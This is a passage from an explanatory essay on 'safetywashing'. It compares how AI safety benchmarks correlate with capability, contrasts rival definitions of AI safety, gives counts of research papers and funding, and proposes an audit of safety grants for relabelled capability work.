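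Ren and colleagues are mainly arguing about priorities. If larger models will make fewer factual mistakes anyway, safety researchers may do more good by working on problems that scale won't solve. But the correlation only compares models with one another, so the best model in a test can still fail too often for a hospital to use, and people may be harmed while they wait for a better one.

A correlation across models also doesn't test any particular technique. Scalable oversight, for example, is research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes a common kind of experiment in which a non-expert supervises a model that knows more about a subject, and an expert then checks how well the supervision worked. Researchers might use GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, for this. GPQA scores have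 a 77.7% correlation with capability, but the experiment measures how well the supervisor did, so the correlation is weak evidence about whether the technique works.

Ren and colleagues nonetheless conclude that many oversight methods are repackaged capability research. They may be right about some methods, but showing it would require testing the methods themselves. They acknowledge that researchers can avoid the problem by comparing techniques on the same model, but argue that people drop such norms when a benchmark becomes popular. Their best example is a part of BBQ that its creators meant only as a check on question answering. They say developers such as Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result.

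More capable models can be less safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may deserve a worse safety rating than GPT-2 because it could help someone design a weapon, which GPT-2 could not. A good safety score for that risk should correlate negatively with capability, at least until developers add effective safeguards.

None of these figures, even a high correlation, is evidence that a researcher or company is only pretending to care about safety. Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which benchmarks would correlate with capability, so a researcher could easily choose a highly correlated one in good faith. People in AI safety disagree about whether safetywashing has to be deliberate, but under the benchmark meaning it doesn't.

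### Which harms count as safety

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a project counts as AI safety research if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or using AI. They think many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but that in practice these researchers reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems or treat the subject as a branch of engineering. Research on bias, privacy and misinformation then ends up on the margins. They want people to judge all these efforts on their merits, and to include researchers who study social harms in political discussions of AI safety.

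Ren and colleagues propose defining safety research as work on goals that can be separated empirically from general capability. Testing hiring software for racial bias would be AI safety research under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition. It could also qualify under Ren and colleagues' definition, since they found that several bias benchmarks had low correlations with capability. It would not count for someone who limits the term to catastrophes. Making a chatbot more truthful by giving it more textbooks would meet Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition if the purpose was to prevent harm, but probably not Ren and colleagues'.

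"AI safety" is an umbrella term, like "nanotechnology". People who prefer a narrow definition worry that a broad one lets a company or funder choose the easier problems and still claim to be working on safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the opposite worry, that attention to speculative disasters takes money and talent away from helping people AI is harming now. Both groups have reason to want the label because funders and policymakers use it.

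The choice of definition also affects what counts as relabelling. If a fairness researcher wins a grant for "AI safety", someone who limits the term to catastrophic risk may call it relabelling, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini would call it an accurate description. Their definition depends on a project's aim, and applicants can easily claim an aim that reviewers would struggle to check. Ren and colleagues' definition is easier to test, but only for properties that researchers can measure well.

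### Counting papers and money

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) best illustrates how much the definition of safety matters, because it counts safety and ethics research within the same set of papers. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They defined safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and put most research on bias and privacy under ethics.

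| What one counts as AI safety | Papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow safety, after a second check | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| Narrow safety, after the first screen only | 3,172 | 4.6% |
| Safety and ethics, after a second check | 6,408 | 9.2% |
| Safety and ethics, after the first screen only | 8,374 | 12.1% |

The largest total is almost four times the smallest. Even the largest leaves out research on the reliability of ordinary AI systems, which the study classified separately. That research includes much of what the NSF's robotics teams do.

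Silva and Oduro chose the narrow definition because AI companies use it to decide which risks require action, and they object to what it leaves out. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. They acknowledge that this is partly because their definition classifies most bias research as ethics. But they also checked how papers about race described the harm, whatever their category, and only 3 of 254 used the language of safety.

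Other counts use different papers and different definitions. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers and used keywords and a language model to find 2,874 about safety, 2,959 about ethics and 609 about both. They counted robustness and explainability as part of safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* page, which uses a very broad definition, lists 11,829 articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024. It puts this at 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. The observatory says in *How we define AI safety tools* that it wrote its own definition because no authoritative one existed.

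The field's growth is much less sensitive to these choices. Silva and Oduro's narrow category rose from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a count of 55,794 papers at three conferences, found a rise from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

That second count also covered the papers' links to AI safety organisations and funders. Such links appeared in 5 of 9 safety papers from 2019, but only 150 of 954 from 2026. Most of the growth therefore came from researchers with no recorded link to the organisations and funders that had promoted the subject. Open Philanthropy was credited in 120 papers over the whole period, by far the most of any charitable funder.

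Those researchers may have taken up safety because others had made it respectable, or because companies now need methods such as alignment training to make products that people want to use. Some may have added the word "safety" to work they were already doing. Both counts rely on titles and abstracts, so they can't show how many did.

Even when "AI safety" is defined narrowly, little of the research addresses some of the risks that motivate the field. In Silva and Oduro's data, 72% of the safety papers were about interpreting models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or alignment training. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about deceptive AI, controlling AI that might be misaligned, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Much of the work on these subjects appears outside the main conferences, so the true share is probably higher.

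Funding totals have the same problem. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* counts only research on risks from advanced AI, and cites an estimate that the effective altruism movement spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. Most of the NSF's first $10.9 million for safe learning-enabled systems probably wouldn't count under that definition, but nearly all of it would under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's. Even with a fixed definition, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s total could be too high or too low. The bulletin warns that its table may count some money twice, as when Coefficient Giving supports an organisation that makes its own grants, and its figure for Coefficient Giving omits grants that aren't public.

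### Auditing AI safety grants for relabelling

Ren and colleagues suggest that researchers present capability work as safety research to appeal to grantmakers, but they give no data on how often this happens. None of the studies described here has audited AI safety grants for relabelling.

An audit could adapt the blind comparison suggested earlier for climate proposals, and set each team's safety proposal beside the ones it sent to other funders in the two years before. Reviewers would judge whether the planned experiments were substantially the same, and then whether those in the safety proposal would help with a named safety problem. In an invented sample of 100 grants, the results might be:

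| | Helps with the safety problem | Doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Same experiments as before | 40 (honest translation) | 15 (relabelling) |
| New experiments | 35 | 10 |

A funder that checked only whether its grants were relevant would count 75 successes, although 40 of those teams were continuing earlier work. Only 15 projects were relabelled, but a critic who treated every continuing project as relabelling would count 55. The reviewers should judge relevance under both a narrow and a broad definition of safety, since some grants would qualify only under the broad one. Teams that won ordinary computer science grants could serve as the comparison group.

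For projects that produced a new training method, the audit could also test whether the safety gain came from higher capability. The auditors would apply the method to an existing model and measure how much its capability and safety scores change. Suppose that, across other models, each extra point on the capability score goes with 8 extra points on the safety benchmark. If the method raises capability by 0.5 points and safety by 10, higher capability would account for about 4 points of the safety gain and something else for the other 6. The test wouldn't work for theory or for research that only studies how models behave.

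Funders could make such audits easier by asking applicants how their work would reduce a specific risk and whether it would also advance capability. Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed such a questionnaire for research papers. Critics expect researchers to fill it in just before the deadline with whatever sounds plausible, which would produce more relabelling. Defenders reply that a specific written claim at least gives reviewers something to challenge. A funder could test this by requiring the questionnaire from a random half of its applicants and comparing the experiments the two groups propose.
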